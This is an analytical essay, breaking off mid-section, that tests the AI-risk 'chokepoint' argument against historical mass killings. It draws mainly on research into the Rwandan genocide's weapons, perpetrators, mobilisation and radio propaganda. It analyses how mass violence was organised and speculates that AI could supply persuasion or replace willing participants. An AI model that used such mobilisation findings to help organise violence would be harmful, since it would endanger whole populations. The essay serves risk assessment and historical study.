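# Mass killing with simple means: does organised human mobilisation refute the argument that mass-casualty routes pass through material chokepoints?

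## What does the chokepoint argument say, and what would refute it?

According to the chokepoint argument, every route to killing on a very large scale passes through a scarce material or process, so guarding a few of these guards against all of them. Nuclear weapons are the model case, because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both are very hard to make, and governments watch over the stocks. People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) reason similarly when they ask which abilities of an AI model could help somebody kill thousands or millions.

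Some of the largest killings of the twentieth century seem to contradict the chokepoint argument. Hundreds of thousands or millions of people died in Rwanda in 1994, in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, and in famines that governments caused or made worse, and none of this required uranium, nerve gas or a cultured virus. Whether these cases contradict the argument depends on how much its users are claiming, which they often leave vague.

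### The argument step by step

In *Nuclear Terrorism*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison puts the nuclear version of the argument simply: "No fissile material, no nuclear explosion, no nuclear terrorism." The world holds a vast but limited amount of this material, and Allison thinks governments can keep it secure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that one bomb takes several kilograms of it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows no private group has ever had one. Fissile material is thus a material bottleneck, a physical input that is hard to obtain and that somebody can control.

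The chokepoint argument extends this reasoning from one weapon to all mass death:

1. Killing on a very large scale needs concentrated energy, as in a nuclear explosion, or a toxic material, such as nerve gas, or an agent that copies itself, such as a virus.
2. To obtain any of these, an attacker must get through at least one stage that is scarce or difficult and that other people can control.
3. The routes to mass death are therefore few, and somebody can write out the list.
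4. Guarding the stages on that list therefore guards against mass death.

This argument is a reconstruction. Writers on AI and weapons tend to hold parts of it, usually for one kind of weapon, and several make remarks that are hard to reconcile with step 1.

Step 2 is strongest for nuclear weapons and weakest for biological ones. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) accepted that nuclear weapons had needed rare materials and that chemical and biological programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. But he warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics "will not require large facilities or rare raw materials". Quantity can stop mattering in biology because, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out, a biological agent replicates, so a small release can grow into a worldwide disaster. Skill, laboratory access and starting material remain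 scarce. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes access to laboratories and sensitive materials as still a barrier, though not an absolute one.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the usual evidence that the barrier is real. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recounts that the cult killed 14 people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also tried and failed to produce anthrax and Ebola, although one of its senior members had trained in virology at Kyoto University. Amodei thinks the barrier is much lower now and that AI could lower it further.

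Bostrom imagines a world without the bottleneck, where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not keep the secret for long or confiscate all the world's glass and metal, and in his scenario many cities are lost. Nuclear bombs happen to be hard to make, so step 2 holds for particular technologies at a particular time, and a discovery can make it false.

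Joy and Bostrom both ask what happens when a scarce thing becomes common. The historical killings instead cast doubt on step 1, the assumption that killing at this scale needs a special agent. Bostrom allows for this, since his definition of "technology" includes organisational techniques and ideologies as well as machines.

A formula in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) illustrates the gap. It breaks an agent's effect on the world into IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, meaning the set of actions the agent is able and permitted to take. Each is scored from 0 to 1, though Luuk offers the sum as an accounting device, not a measurement. Much of the paper recommends bottlenecks, such as compulsory approvals and restricted knowledge. But the last term contains only control, so it can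 stay large even when intelligence and knowledge are close to zero. Luuk's example is a leader of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and uses it to do enormous harm. Keeping technical secrets from such a leader would change very little.

### Why it appeals to people who test AI models

A developer cannot test a new model for every possible danger, but it can test for a short list of mass-casualty routes. Specialists can write questions about one kind of weapon, measure how much the model helps, and build a filter for that subject, without anyone having to judge every conversation about politics, farming or the army.

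They try to measure uplift, which is how much a technology raises someone's chance of causing harm compared with what that person could do without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that information relevant to biological and chemical weapons is already on the internet, and that AI lets novices find it and put it in context faster than internet searches alone would. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. A figure for uplift means little without the starting probability, because doubling a chance of one in a thousand adds far less risk than doubling a chance of one in four.

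Weapons risks are also easier to test because testers can check each step in a short causal chain. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as intentional and linear, meaning that a malicious person uses a capable model and the harm follows directly. A political movement has no comparable chain, because its effects depend on how thousands of other people respond.

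None of this shows that the list is complete. Chin finds the existing ways of sorting catastrophic AI risks "fairly subjective". In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists biological weapons, cyberweapons and new dangerous technologies, and says the new technologies may be impossible to predict. It applies chokepoint reasoning to cyberattacks, arguing that they are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence on their own and that the worst danger would probably come from some other weapon they give access to. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, has a broader list of capabilities that could lead to mass harm, which includes persuasion and political strategy as well as weapons development.

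There is still a case for keeping lists narrow. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, complain that "weapons of mass destruction" has lost its fixed meaning, and cite the official labelling of the drug fentanyl as an example. Treaties depend on the term, and planners who pursue every imaginable scenario neglect the weapons that states already hold. Arnold and Mauroni want evidence from real incidents before a scenario drives policy. It is reasonable to ask for such evidence from speculation about AI, but for mass killing with machetes or by hunger, it clearly already exists.

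### What one counterexample can do

Much of the chokepoint argument's practical value comes from its claim that every route to mass death passes through a material bottleneck. If only most routes did, a government would still know where to spend first, but it couldn't stop looking for other routes once it had guarded all the bottlenecks. Because the claim covers every route, a single route to mass death without a material bottleneck would refute it, however many others have one.

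Three kinds of case are candidates:

- The Rwandan genocide killed somewhere between 500,000 and 800,000 people by most estimates, the great majority of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days.
- Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia, from 1975 to 1979, cost about 1.5 to 2 million lives, around a fifth of the population.
- State-made famines were larger still. Estimates for the Soviet famine of 1932–33 run from about 5 to 8 million deaths, and for the Chinese famine of 1959–61 from about 15 million to more than 40 million.

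Much of the chokepoint argument still holds despite a counterexample such as Rwanda. Guarding uranium, for example, still prevents nuclear bombs. As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that pathway, but a claim about overall risk requires examining the alternatives.

A defender of the argument can also look for a bottleneck that the critic has missed. *Machetes and Firearms* (Verwimp 2006) describes the machete as a farm tool that most Rwandan households owned and the weapon widely believed to have done most of the killing. But the study also deals with guns, so anyone who cites Rwanda has to ask how far the killing depended on them. Another possible bottleneck is the state. If "scarce process" includes commanding a government, all three kinds of case may pass through a chokepoint after all. This saves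 the argument but makes it much less useful, because customs officers can't seize a government the way they seize centrifuge parts, and a test of a model's chemistry doesn't measure who holds power.

The defender may instead say that the killings were too small. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which today means more than a billion people. No case here comes near that. Chin's threshold for a catastrophe includes "several million fatalities", which the great famines reached and Rwanda did not. Cambodia lost more than 15 per cent of its own people, but no government rules the world as the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia. The fairest threshold is probably the one used by people who worry about AI and weapons. Amodei fears attacks with casualties "potentially in the millions or more". The famines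 plainly meet that threshold, and Cambodia meets it too. Rwanda falls somewhat short, though it shows how fast such killing can happen.

### Mass killing and genocide

The term "genocide" is too broad in one respect to serve as a common name for the cases. In law, it means acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. *Managing outrage over genocide* explains that the United Nations definition includes preventing births and transferring children, while most later attention has gone to killing.

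The legal definition of genocide is also too narrow, because its list of protected groups omits political groups and social classes. Most of those who died in Cambodia belonged to the same ethnic majority as their rulers, and many died as supposed class enemies or traitors. Famines are hard to classify because a court would require proof of intent to destroy the group, and historians disagree about whether particular governments meant people to starve or pressed on with a policy after learning that they were starving.

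Mass killing, the broader term, is the intentional killing of a very large number of non-combatants, including by conditions that the killers impose on them. It clearly covers Rwanda and the executions in Cambodia, but it covers a famine only where there is good evidence of intent. The chokepoint argument, however, is about which routes to mass death somebody could take on purpose, so even a famine that began in error can show that control of food is enough to kill millions.

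### Three versions of the argument

People who use the argument may mean any of three things by it, and the same history bears on each differently.

In its strong form, the argument is that every mass-casualty route passes through a material bottleneck. A single well-documented case would refute it if the deaths reached the agreed scale and the killing did not depend on a scarce material. Who did the killing and how many people they needed do not matter.

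On the small-group version, every route *open to a small group* passes through a material bottleneck. This is closer to what most of the writers above worry about. Amodei reasons that mass destruction takes both motive and ability, which seldom occur together because a person skilled enough to release a plague usually has a career and a great deal to lose. Bostrom argues that a few people in any large population will want to destroy for its own sake, so the danger comes when the task is easy enough for those few. In one of Bostrom's imagined cases, five people working for a year might be enough. Such people could not carry out a plan that needs tens of thousands of helpers, since they would first have to win over people who do not share their wish.

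A historical case therefore refutes the small-group version only if a handful of people did the killing, or could have done it, without a state, an army or a mass following. The count must include everyone whose cooperation the killing required, not just the leaders. This is why mobilisation (getting many people to act together through orders, pressure, reward, fear or persuasion) is crucial. If Rwanda's organisers needed a government and a large part of the population, Rwanda refutes the strong version but not the small-group version.

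According to the AI version of the argument, AI makes a route much easier only if that route has a material bottleneck. History can't refute this by itself, because the organisers of past mass killings had no language models. It can show what they were short of, and evidence about present-day AI can then show whether a model supplies it. The right comparison is between organisers with a model and the same organisers with only the tools they already had, such as radio and a chain of command. Amodei suggests one possible shortage when he remarks that autocracies today need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. If a shortage of willing people was the main constraint in Rwanda or Cambodia, a system that could persuade or replace people might matter more than one that answers questions about chemistry. AI would have had much less to add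 if plenty of people were willing once the order came.

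## How did the Rwandan genocide kill so many people with simple weapons?

Most victims of the Rwandan genocide died from blows with farm tools and clubs, so it seems to be the clearest counterexample to the chokepoint argument. But the killers also had guns, an army and a government, and the strength of the counterexample depends largely on how much of the killing relied on each.

In 1994 Rwanda had more than seven million people, most of them farmers. Roughly nine in ten Rwandans were Hutu and one in ten Tutsi. The two groups spoke the same language and often intermarried, but Belgian colonial officials had treated the Tutsi as a separate and superior race. Verwimp describes how a revolution between 1959 and 1962 put Hutu politicians in power and drove thousands of Tutsi abroad. In October 1990 about 7,000 rebels, mostly former refugees and their sons, invaded from Uganda as the Rwandan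 Patriotic Front (RPF). A low-level civil war followed, and in 1993 the government and the rebels signed a peace agreement to share power.

On 6 April 1994 two missiles brought down the plane carrying President Juvénal Habyarimana. Rogall (2015), in *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide*, notes that responsibility for the attack is still disputed. Within hours Hutu extremists took over key government positions, and the Presidential Guard killed moderate politicians in the capital, Kigali, including the prime minister. Soldiers and militiamen set up roadblocks and killed anyone they took for a Tutsi. The killing then spread across the country and continued until the RPF won the war in July.

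The government already had officials almost everywhere. According to *Rwanda's Ordinary Killers* (McDoom, 2005), a prefect ran each of the 11 prefectures, a burgomaster each of the 145 communes, a conseiller each of the roughly 1,500 sectors, and a responsable each of the about 6,300 cellules. A cellule had roughly a thousand residents, and within it one person was responsible for each group of ten households. These people kept count of births, deaths and moves, and they knew who was Tutsi.

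McDoom's account of a cellule in Maraba, in the south, shows how much the chain of command mattered. The burgomaster and the conseiller at first urged villagers not to join the attacks coming from a neighbouring prefecture. On 17 April the new president visited, and the authorities removed the Tutsi prefect, who opposed the genocide. The burgomaster changed sides that evening. Two days later the cellule had attack groups and roadblocks, and only 26 of its 84 Tutsi residents survived. In Nkuli, in the north, the conseiller, party extremists, villagers and soldiers from a nearby camp began the killing on 7 April. Within two days they had killed 88 per cent of the local Tutsi.

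### The death toll

The death toll is political because people use it to argue about who the victims were and whether other killings of the time deserve equal attention. A Rwandan government census in 2000 counted 1,074,017 victims, about 94 per cent of them Tutsi. At the low end, the political scientists Christian Davenport and Allan Stam have put Tutsi deaths as low as 206,000.

A more careful method subtracts the number of Tutsi who survived from the number living in Rwanda just before the genocide. Both numbers are uncertain, and most of the scholarly work goes into estimating them.

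The 1991 national census counted 597,459 Tutsi, or 8.4 per cent of the population, which is almost certainly too low. Ethnic quotas limited Tutsi access to schools and public jobs, so Tutsi families had reason to tell census takers they were Hutu. It was harder to deceive local officials who had known them for years. McDoom (2020), in *Contested Counting*, compared the census with local records from the northern prefecture of Ruhengeri and found that the census undercounted Tutsi there by about 14 per cent. McDoom therefore used local records for the whole country from 1983, in which Tutsi made up 10.8 per cent of the population. Applied to a population of about 7.4 million in April 1994, that share gives some 800,000 Tutsi.

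McDoom uses a 2006 count by Rwanda's statistics institute, which found 309,000 survivors. The count defined survivors broadly and included nearly 32,000 widows and widowers, some of whom were Hutu. Excluding them all lowers the figure to 278,000. Subtracting these two figures from the Tutsi population before the genocide gives between 491,000 and 522,000 Tutsi deaths, nearly two thirds of the Tutsi in the country.

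Verpoorten (2020), in *How Many Died in Rwanda?*, makes the same subtraction with local records from 1987, in which the Tutsi share was 10.63 per cent, and estimates that there were about 812,000 Tutsi before the genocide. But she distrusts the later survivor counts, because survivors could by then claim support, which gave people a reason to come forward, and because returning exiles may have been included. In the three prefectures with the highest share of Tutsi, only about a quarter of the Tutsi had survived. Verpoorten assumes 150,000 to 250,000 survivors nationally, which gives 562,000 to 662,000 deaths.

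The two scholars thus agree almost exactly on how many Tutsi there were, and nearly all of their disagreement is about how many survived. Neither the government's figure nor the lowest estimates fit the population records well. McDoom points out that a million Tutsi dead plus 309,000 survivors would have made the Tutsi 17.8 per cent of the population, slightly more than in colonial times, despite the exodus around independence. The low estimate starts from only 506,000 Tutsi, fewer than in a census that had already missed many.

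McDoom's and Verpoorten's estimates count only Tutsi victims. The killers also attacked Hutu who opposed the government or refused to join in, and RPF soldiers killed Hutu civilians as they advanced. Estimates of the RPF killings range from 25,000 to 45,000, which McDoom treats as a minimum. Verpoorten's guess of 542,000 Hutu deaths covers the whole decade and includes deaths from disease in refugee camps, so it doesn't belong in a total for the hundred days.

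### How far the killing was low-technology

The best evidence on weapons comes from one prefecture, Kibuye, in western Rwanda. Between 1996 and 1999, the survivors' organisation Ibuka sent some two hundred people around the prefecture's cellules to record the name of every Tutsi victim and, where known, the weapon used. Verwimp analysed the resulting file of 59,050 deaths, equal to 83 per cent of the Tutsi counted there in the 1991 census.

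| Weapon or cause | Deaths | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Machete | 31,117 | 52.8% |
| Club | 9,779 | 16.6% |
| Gun or rifle | 8,706 | 14.7% |
| Grenade | 1,058 | 1.8% |
| Other, including farm tools, fire and drowning | 4,370 | 7.4% |
| Unknown | 4,020 | 6.8% |

In Kibuye, machetes and clubs account for about seven deaths in ten, so the label "low-technology" is broadly right, though less so than people often suppose. Guns and grenades killed nearly 10,000 people there, more than one in six of the victims whose weapon is on record. A government study of the whole country attributed 37.9 per cent of deaths to machetes, 16.8 per cent to clubs and 14.8 per cent to firearms, but Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, warns that nobody can verify it.

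Ibuka's data collectors had no statistical training, did poor work in two communes, and recorded the date of death for only 43 per cent of victims. Verwimp dropped the two communes from his main analysis and weighted the rest to make up for the missing dates.

Firearms killed a larger share of victims in large massacres than elsewhere. Verwimp defines a large massacre as at least 100 deaths in one place in less than three days. About 44 per cent of the victims whose place of death he could establish died in one. In several of these massacres, firearms (including grenades) caused 60 to 80 per cent of the deaths. After allowing for a victim's age, occupation and commune, and for the date, he found that people who died in large massacres were about 30 percentage points more likely than other victims to have been killed by a firearm. Differences by age and occupation were smaller. Firearms killed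 20 to 25 per cent of victims in their early twenties, against 10 per cent of those in their late fifties. Victims with jobs outside farming, who tended to have standing in the community, were 13 percentage points more likely than farmers to have been killed by a firearm.

Verwimp attributes the use of simple weapons to a shortage of guns and ammunition. In 1991 the army's chief of staff proposed a gun for every ten households, but there weren't enough guns, and he later suggested that civilians learn to use machetes, spears and bows. In Verwimp's account, the organisers saved ammunition for attacks on churches, schools and stadiums where many Tutsi had taken refuge, and for killing people who might lead resistance.

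Firearms were scarce whether or not anyone deliberately saved bullets. Part of the pattern in firearm deaths may reflect where soldiers went, because they had most of the guns. Verwimp allows that army units, visiting militias and the size of local stocks may explain why some communes had so many more firearm deaths than others.

There was a material constraint in Rwanda, but it did surprisingly little to limit the number of deaths. In Kibuye, more than 45,000 people died by known means other than guns and grenades. Guns may have contributed to some of these deaths, because armed men could break a crowd's resistance or stop people from escaping, and the table lists those then killed by machete under "machete". A list of weapons therefore can't show how many people would have survived if the attackers had had no guns.

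Guns would make a poor chokepoint, though a defender of the chokepoint argument could use this evidence to call them the hidden bottleneck. Every army has rifles, and Human Rights Watch, which Verwimp cites, found before the genocide that the government was buying weapons partly by pledging the future harvest of a tea plantation. Machetes would be practically impossible to control. In a 1984 survey, 83 per cent of rural households owned at least one, and nearly all owned a hoe.

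### How many people took part

If the organisers used simple weapons in place of scarce ones, they needed many more people. Before Straus's work, guesses at the number of perpetrators ranged from tens of thousands to three million, which would have been every Hutu adult in the country.

Straus defines a perpetrator as anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian, even if that person struck nobody. His figure excludes people who only looted or only went on night patrols. In 2002 he interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 prisons, nearly all chosen at random from those who had confessed and been sentenced. He asked how large their attack group was and how many cellules its members came from. Prisoners seemed less likely to lie about this than about their motives, because they had little to gain by misstating a group's size if they did not have to name its members. Only one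 of the 210 had attacked alone. Among the 166 who could answer both questions, the average was 22 attackers per cellule.

Straus built his estimate up from there:

1. He judged that genocide took place in 133 of the 145 communes. At 44 cellules per commune, that makes 5,852 cellules, and 22 perpetrators in each gives 128,744.
2. The prisoners had described single attacks, but the membership of the groups changed over the hundred days. He therefore raised the number to between 30 and 35 per cellule.
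3. The prisoners had described groups of civilians, so he added 10,000 for soldiers and militiamen, a quarter of those he thought were in the country. The total was now between 185,560 and 214,820.
4. In 11 communes there were few Tutsi, or the RPF arrived early. There he used 15 to 20 per cellule, which brought the total down to between 178,300 and 207,560.

Straus rounded this to between 175,000 and 210,000 people, or 14 to 17 per cent of adult Hutu men. The biggest correction, from 22 to over 30 per cellule, has the least evidence behind it. He writes that he knew of no systematic way to calculate it and gave his best estimate. He also assumed that groups were of similar size everywhere, though the averages in his sample ranged from 10 per cellule in Gikongoro to 38 in Butare.

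*Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell, 2023) used records of about 1.6 million trials in the gacaca, community courts that Rwanda set up to try people for genocide crimes. Because one person could face several trials, the researchers matched the records to estimate how many separate people the courts had found guilty, which came to between 847,233 and 888,307. Most of them, between about 618,000 and 654,000, were found guilty only of property crimes such as looting. Between 229,069 and 234,155 were found guilty of violence.

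The figure of 850,000 or more does not contradict Straus's 200,000, because it consists mostly of people he deliberately left out. The comparable figure is about 230,000 violent offenders, slightly above his range. Prison interviews and court files rarely agree so closely. Other scholars have given higher estimates. McDoom's later estimate is 423,000, and in *Why Some Killed and Others Did Not* (McDoom, 2020) he concludes that one Hutu man in five committed an act of violence. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues think that earlier work with gacaca data relied on less complete and less precise records, but they also say that no court data can capture everyone who took part.

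### How unequal the killing was

In a count of perpetrators, a man who stood at the back of a crowd counts the same as a man who threw grenades. The prisoners in Straus's study admitted to an average of only 0.7 killings each, and he used that figure to show how unequally the killing may have been distributed.

Suppose there were 200,000 perpetrators and 500,000 victims, and that 180,000 of the perpetrators were ordinary civilians who killed at the rate the prisoners admitted. These civilians would have killed 126,000 people, or about a quarter of the victims. The other 20,000 perpetrators (soldiers, militiamen and exceptionally zealous civilians) would have killed the remaining 374,000, about 19 each. A tenth of the perpetrators would then have done about three quarters of the killing.

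Straus offers this as an illustration and says the exact numbers are probably wrong. They depend heavily on prisoners telling the truth. If the civilians had killed 1.4 people each, twice what they admitted, they would account for half the deaths. The general idea is still plausible, since many victims died in large massacres where one man with a rifle or grenades could kill ten or more.

If firearms caused fewer than a fifth of deaths, as in Kibuye, and the core group was responsible for three quarters, then its members must have killed most of their victims with machetes, clubs and other simple weapons. Alternatively, the illustration may attribute too many of the deaths to the core group. In either case, the number of guns is a poor guide to the number of deaths.

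In the gacaca study, 11 per cent of violent offenders accounted for a quarter of the violent crimes, a less unequal distribution than Straus found. The two results are compatible because the study counted offences while Straus estimated deaths, and a single offence at a church or a stadium could have had dozens of victims.

The size of the core group matters most for the small-group version of the chokepoint argument. Even without the ordinary civilians, Straus's illustration includes 20,000 killers, many of them soldiers paid by a government, and no terrorist cell is close to that size.

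### What the armed groups added

Armed men turned up in many villages where civilians went on to kill, but this doesn't prove that they caused the killing. Commanders may have sent them where the neighbours were already killing, or where the neighbours were holding back. A simple comparison between villages can't separate these possibilities. To do so, Rogall needed something that changed where armed men went but had no other effect on what villagers did, and he used rain on dirt tracks.

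The army and the militias travelled by motor vehicle, mostly from Kigali and other towns along the few good roads. To reach most villages they had to leave those roads for dirt tracks, and the genocide overlapped with a rainy season. For 1,433 villages (officially "sectors", with about 4,900 people each), Rogall estimated how much rain fell during the hundred days along the line between the village and the nearest main road. He multiplied this by the distance, because mud is a greater obstacle on a long track than on a short one.

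Distance alone would have been a bad measure because remote villages differ in income, schooling and much else. Rogall therefore held constant the distance to the road, the rainfall in the village and the normal rainfall along the track at that time of year. The remaining variation came from whether each track happened to be wetter than usual in those weeks of 1994.

He had no list of killers, so he used gacaca prosecutions. About 77,000 cases fell into a category for leaders, notorious killers and people accused of rape or sexual torture, and he took these to represent the armed groups. He took about 430,000 cases of other killings and assaults to represent civilians.

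For a village at an average distance from the road, one standard deviation more rain kept away about 16 armed men, against an average of 52. Villages that were harder to reach also had fewer civilian killers. Combining the two results, Rogall found that one per cent more armed men led to about 1.3 per cent more civilian perpetrators. Since there were 5.6 civilian cases for every armed-group case, each additional armed man brought in about 7.3 more civilian perpetrators (5.6 × 1.3). The published version of the paper, Rogall (2021), has the same figure.

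The effect is about twice as large as the plain correlation between armed men and civilian killers. Rogall takes this as a sign that commanders sent their men to places where few civilians would otherwise have joined in.

One objection is that rain may also have kept civilians at home. Rogall replies that civilians mostly killed close to home, few had cars, and a curfew was in force. When he used only the rain of the first five days, when he could be surest of the curfew, the estimate changed little but became much less precise. He also repeated the analysis with the rain of every year from 1983 to 2014. The rain of 1994 predicted the violence better than that of almost any other year, as we would expect if muddy tracks were the cause.

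I would be less sure of the figure 7.3 itself than of the direction of the effect.

One man could face prosecution in several places, and this was most likely for members of the armed groups, who moved around. The category used to represent them also includes local officials and policemen who stayed in their own areas. Errors in either count would change the ratio of 5.6 and therefore the figure of 7.3.

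The best-known figure from this research is larger. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Mobilizing the masses to murder* (2021), some 50,000 soldiers and militiamen, a tenth of all perpetrators, were "ultimately responsible for over 80 percent of the Tutsi deaths". That includes deaths they caused indirectly, since Rogall's paper calls them "directly and indirectly responsible" for about 83 per cent of deaths. The figure therefore differs from Straus's illustration, in which a tenth of the perpetrators did three quarters of the killing themselves. Roughly, Rogall counts each of the 50,000 men together with about seven civilians, which gives a little over 400,000 of the 507,000 prosecutions. He then converts perpetrators into deaths by assuming that everyone killed at the same rate.

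On that assumption, the 50,000 men would themselves have killed only about a tenth of the victims, and civilians they had drawn in would have killed the rest of the 83 per cent. Straus's three quarters, by contrast, are victims the core group killed itself. Rogall thinks his assumption is too cautious, and that the share would approach 90 per cent if each armed man had killed five times as many people as each of the other killers. He also calculates his total from 800,000 victims, well above McDoom's and Verpoorten's estimates, though this affects the number of deaths and not the percentage.

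It is harder to establish how a few dozen outsiders could have such an effect. On average, about 33 of them came to a village of nearly 5,000 people. They could hardly have forced a hostile village to kill, and according to the association's summary, united resistance would probably have overwhelmed them. Rogall had no direct record of what the men did on arrival, so he worked out what pattern of violence to expect if they mainly used force, and what pattern to expect if they mainly gave orders and set an example. Most villages fitted the second pattern. Force fitted better in about 9 per cent, where marriages between Hutu and Tutsi were common. He also argues that the men had to be there in person, and that broadcasts from RTLM, the radio station that called for the killing of Tutsi, could not have replaced them.

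### Practice on Saturdays

Rwandans were already used to turning out when an official called, so the armed groups did not have to teach them to do it. Since 1974 the government had required them to do unpaid community work, known as umuganda, on Saturdays. Local leaders supervised them as they dug ditches to control erosion and repaired roads, and meetings before or after the work promoted the ruling party.

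*Preparing for genocide* (Bonnier, Poulsen, Rogall et al., 2020) tested whether these Saturday work meetings affected the killing. Nobody had recorded attendance, so the study again used rain. Heavy rain would have spoiled or cancelled the work, so a village with more wet Saturdays should have had fewer meetings. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of rainy Saturdays before the genocide reduced civilian violence by 17 per cent.

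In slides on an earlier version, Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues (2016) counted Saturdays with more than 10 millimetres of rain between October 1990 and March 1994. Each additional rainy Saturday lowered the share of Hutu civilians who took part in violence by 0.32 percentage points, where the average share was 7.7 per cent. Rain on the other six days of the week made no difference, which is good evidence that the effect did not arise simply because wet places were more peaceful or prosperous.

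The effect came entirely from areas under pro-Hutu parties. In their working paper, Bonnier, Poulsen and colleagues (2015) report suggestive signs of the reverse where opposition parties governed, as if meetings there had eased hostility. What leaders did with the meetings therefore seems to have mattered, since regular assembly did not in itself make people violent. The study can't separate the effect of propaganda at the meetings from that of the habit of gathering under orders, and the researchers think both played a part.

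### Why people joined

In a 2005 study, McDoom concluded that mass participation required both a widespread belief that the war was a Tutsi attempt to restore old oppression and the state's commitment to the genocide. Once officials had made that commitment, people joined for reasons that included coercion, greed, conformity, habit and racism. Two popular explanations are that Rwandans obeyed any order and that Hutu had always hated Tutsi, but he found that neither was sufficient. He interviewed people in four cellules and surveyed 296 people in two prefectures, including both prisoners and residents whom nobody had accused.

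In *The Order of Genocide*, Straus gives more weight to the war, the strength of the state and the pressure that came with it than to mass ethnic hatred. The *Review of Straus, The Order of Genocide* (2007) explains that the threat from the RPF and the president's death did much to motivate the local instigators, while most other participants were more afraid of what fellow Hutu would do to them if they refused. This is compatible with Rogall's results because, although thirty-three strangers could not coerce a whole village at once, they and a few local enthusiasts could frighten one household at a time. According to the review, recruiters did work by household.

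People also joined for gain. Verwimp writes that organisers handed out money, promised jobs and land, and encouraged participants to rape Tutsi women. In one cellule McDoom studied, the men leading the raids told the crowd not to eat the cattle until the work was finished. About three quarters of the people found guilty in the gacaca courts had committed only property crimes, so many Rwandans evidently looted without joining an attack themselves.

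Nearly all the evidence on motives comes from what perpetrators said long afterwards. Emilie Caspar, who studied interviews with former perpetrators in Rwanda and Cambodia, found that many said they had followed orders. Some also spoke of group pressure, fear for their lives and hateful propaganda. Convicted killers, however, have reason to say they had no choice. Luft (2019), in *The Contribution of Social Movement Theory to Understanding Genocide*, adds that prisoners may have reshaped their memories by talking to one another, and that the government's re-education programme may have influenced their accounts. Straus, too, considered answers about motive among the least reliable that his prisoners gave. Rogall's evidence doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and in the published paper he too concludes that the armed groups relied on civilians' obedience. But his evidence is a pattern of prosecutions,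 which can't show whether a man obeyed out of respect, fear or hope of taking a neighbour's property.

The people who took part were fairly ordinary. McDoom's later survey of 294 Rwandans found few statistically significant differences between those who committed violence and those who did not. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues put the median age of participants at 34, which suggests they were not mainly young militiamen, and nearly 90 per cent were men. Where people lived and whom they knew seems to have mattered more than their character. According to LSE's *Social networks and close quarters*, McDoom found that participants tended to live in clusters and belong to close social networks, while someone living alone at the top of a hill was much less likely to take part.

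## Did radio and social media make people kill?

By their own account, most Rwandan perpetrators joined after somebody approached them in person. Popular accounts give a much larger role to the radio station RTLM. Roméo Dallaire, who commanded the United Nations force in Rwanda, wrote that radio there was "akin to the voice of God", and the station is commonly nicknamed "radio machete". Straus quotes many such descriptions in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* and thinks they are greatly exaggerated.

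The disagreement matters for the small-group version of the chokepoint argument. A handful of people with a studio and a transmitter might start a mass killing if broadcasts could turn listeners into killers. But if broadcasts only helped an army, a party and thousands of officials do what they were already doing, the organisers still needed all those people.

### Three ways a broadcast could add killers

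A broadcast can change what people believe or want. RTLM's presenters called Tutsi cockroaches, accused Tutsi civilians of conspiring with the rebels, and described killing them as self-defence. Some listeners may have come to hate or fear people they had lived beside for years.

A broadcast can also signal that killing is permitted and that others will join in, which may lead people to take part even if their opinions have not changed. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) points out that anyone listening to RTLM could tell that the new government would not punish people for killing Tutsi or taking their property. Listeners also heard that Hutu who refused to help counted as accomplices of the enemy, so they knew that refusing was dangerous. Joining an attack is also safer in a crowd, so people who expected others to join had more reason to do so themselves.

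Finally, a broadcast can pass on instructions. RTLM sometimes told its listeners where to find particular people. Danning's *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018) reports that the station also read out the licence plates of people trying to escape. Such information mainly helps people who are already willing to kill, so it may raise the number of victims without adding many perpetrators.

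RTLM was well placed to do all three. Hutu hard-liners with close ties to the government launched it in July 1993, and its pop music, gossip and phone-in shows soon made it the most popular station in the country. On the morning after the president's death, the state-run Radio Rwanda apparently played only classical music, while RTLM reported the news. After the extremists took over the government, RTLM in effect broadcast on their behalf.

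### Hills between the transmitter and the village

Comparing villages that could hear RTLM with villages that could not would be misleading, because its founders probably put the transmitters where they expected a sympathetic audience. Those areas might have been more or less violent than others even without radio. Yanagizawa-Drott avoided this problem by using differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills. A hill between a transmitter and a village weakens the signal, so two villages at the same distance and altitude can have very different reception for reasons unrelated to politics.

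RTLM had one transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a weaker one in Kigali. With radio engineers' software, Yanagizawa-Drott predicted the signal for each 90-metre square of land and calculated the share of each village that had reception. He compared villages only with others in the same commune, and held constant each village's distance from the transmitter, its altitude and the ruggedness of its own land. Most of the remaining variation in reception came from hills that happened to lie between the transmitter and the village. None of the village characteristics he checked was correlated with this variation.

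He measured violence by the number of gacaca prosecutions in 1,065 of the country's 1,513 villages. Like Rogall, he used the courts' categories to separate militia violence from violence by other civilians, which he calls individual violence.

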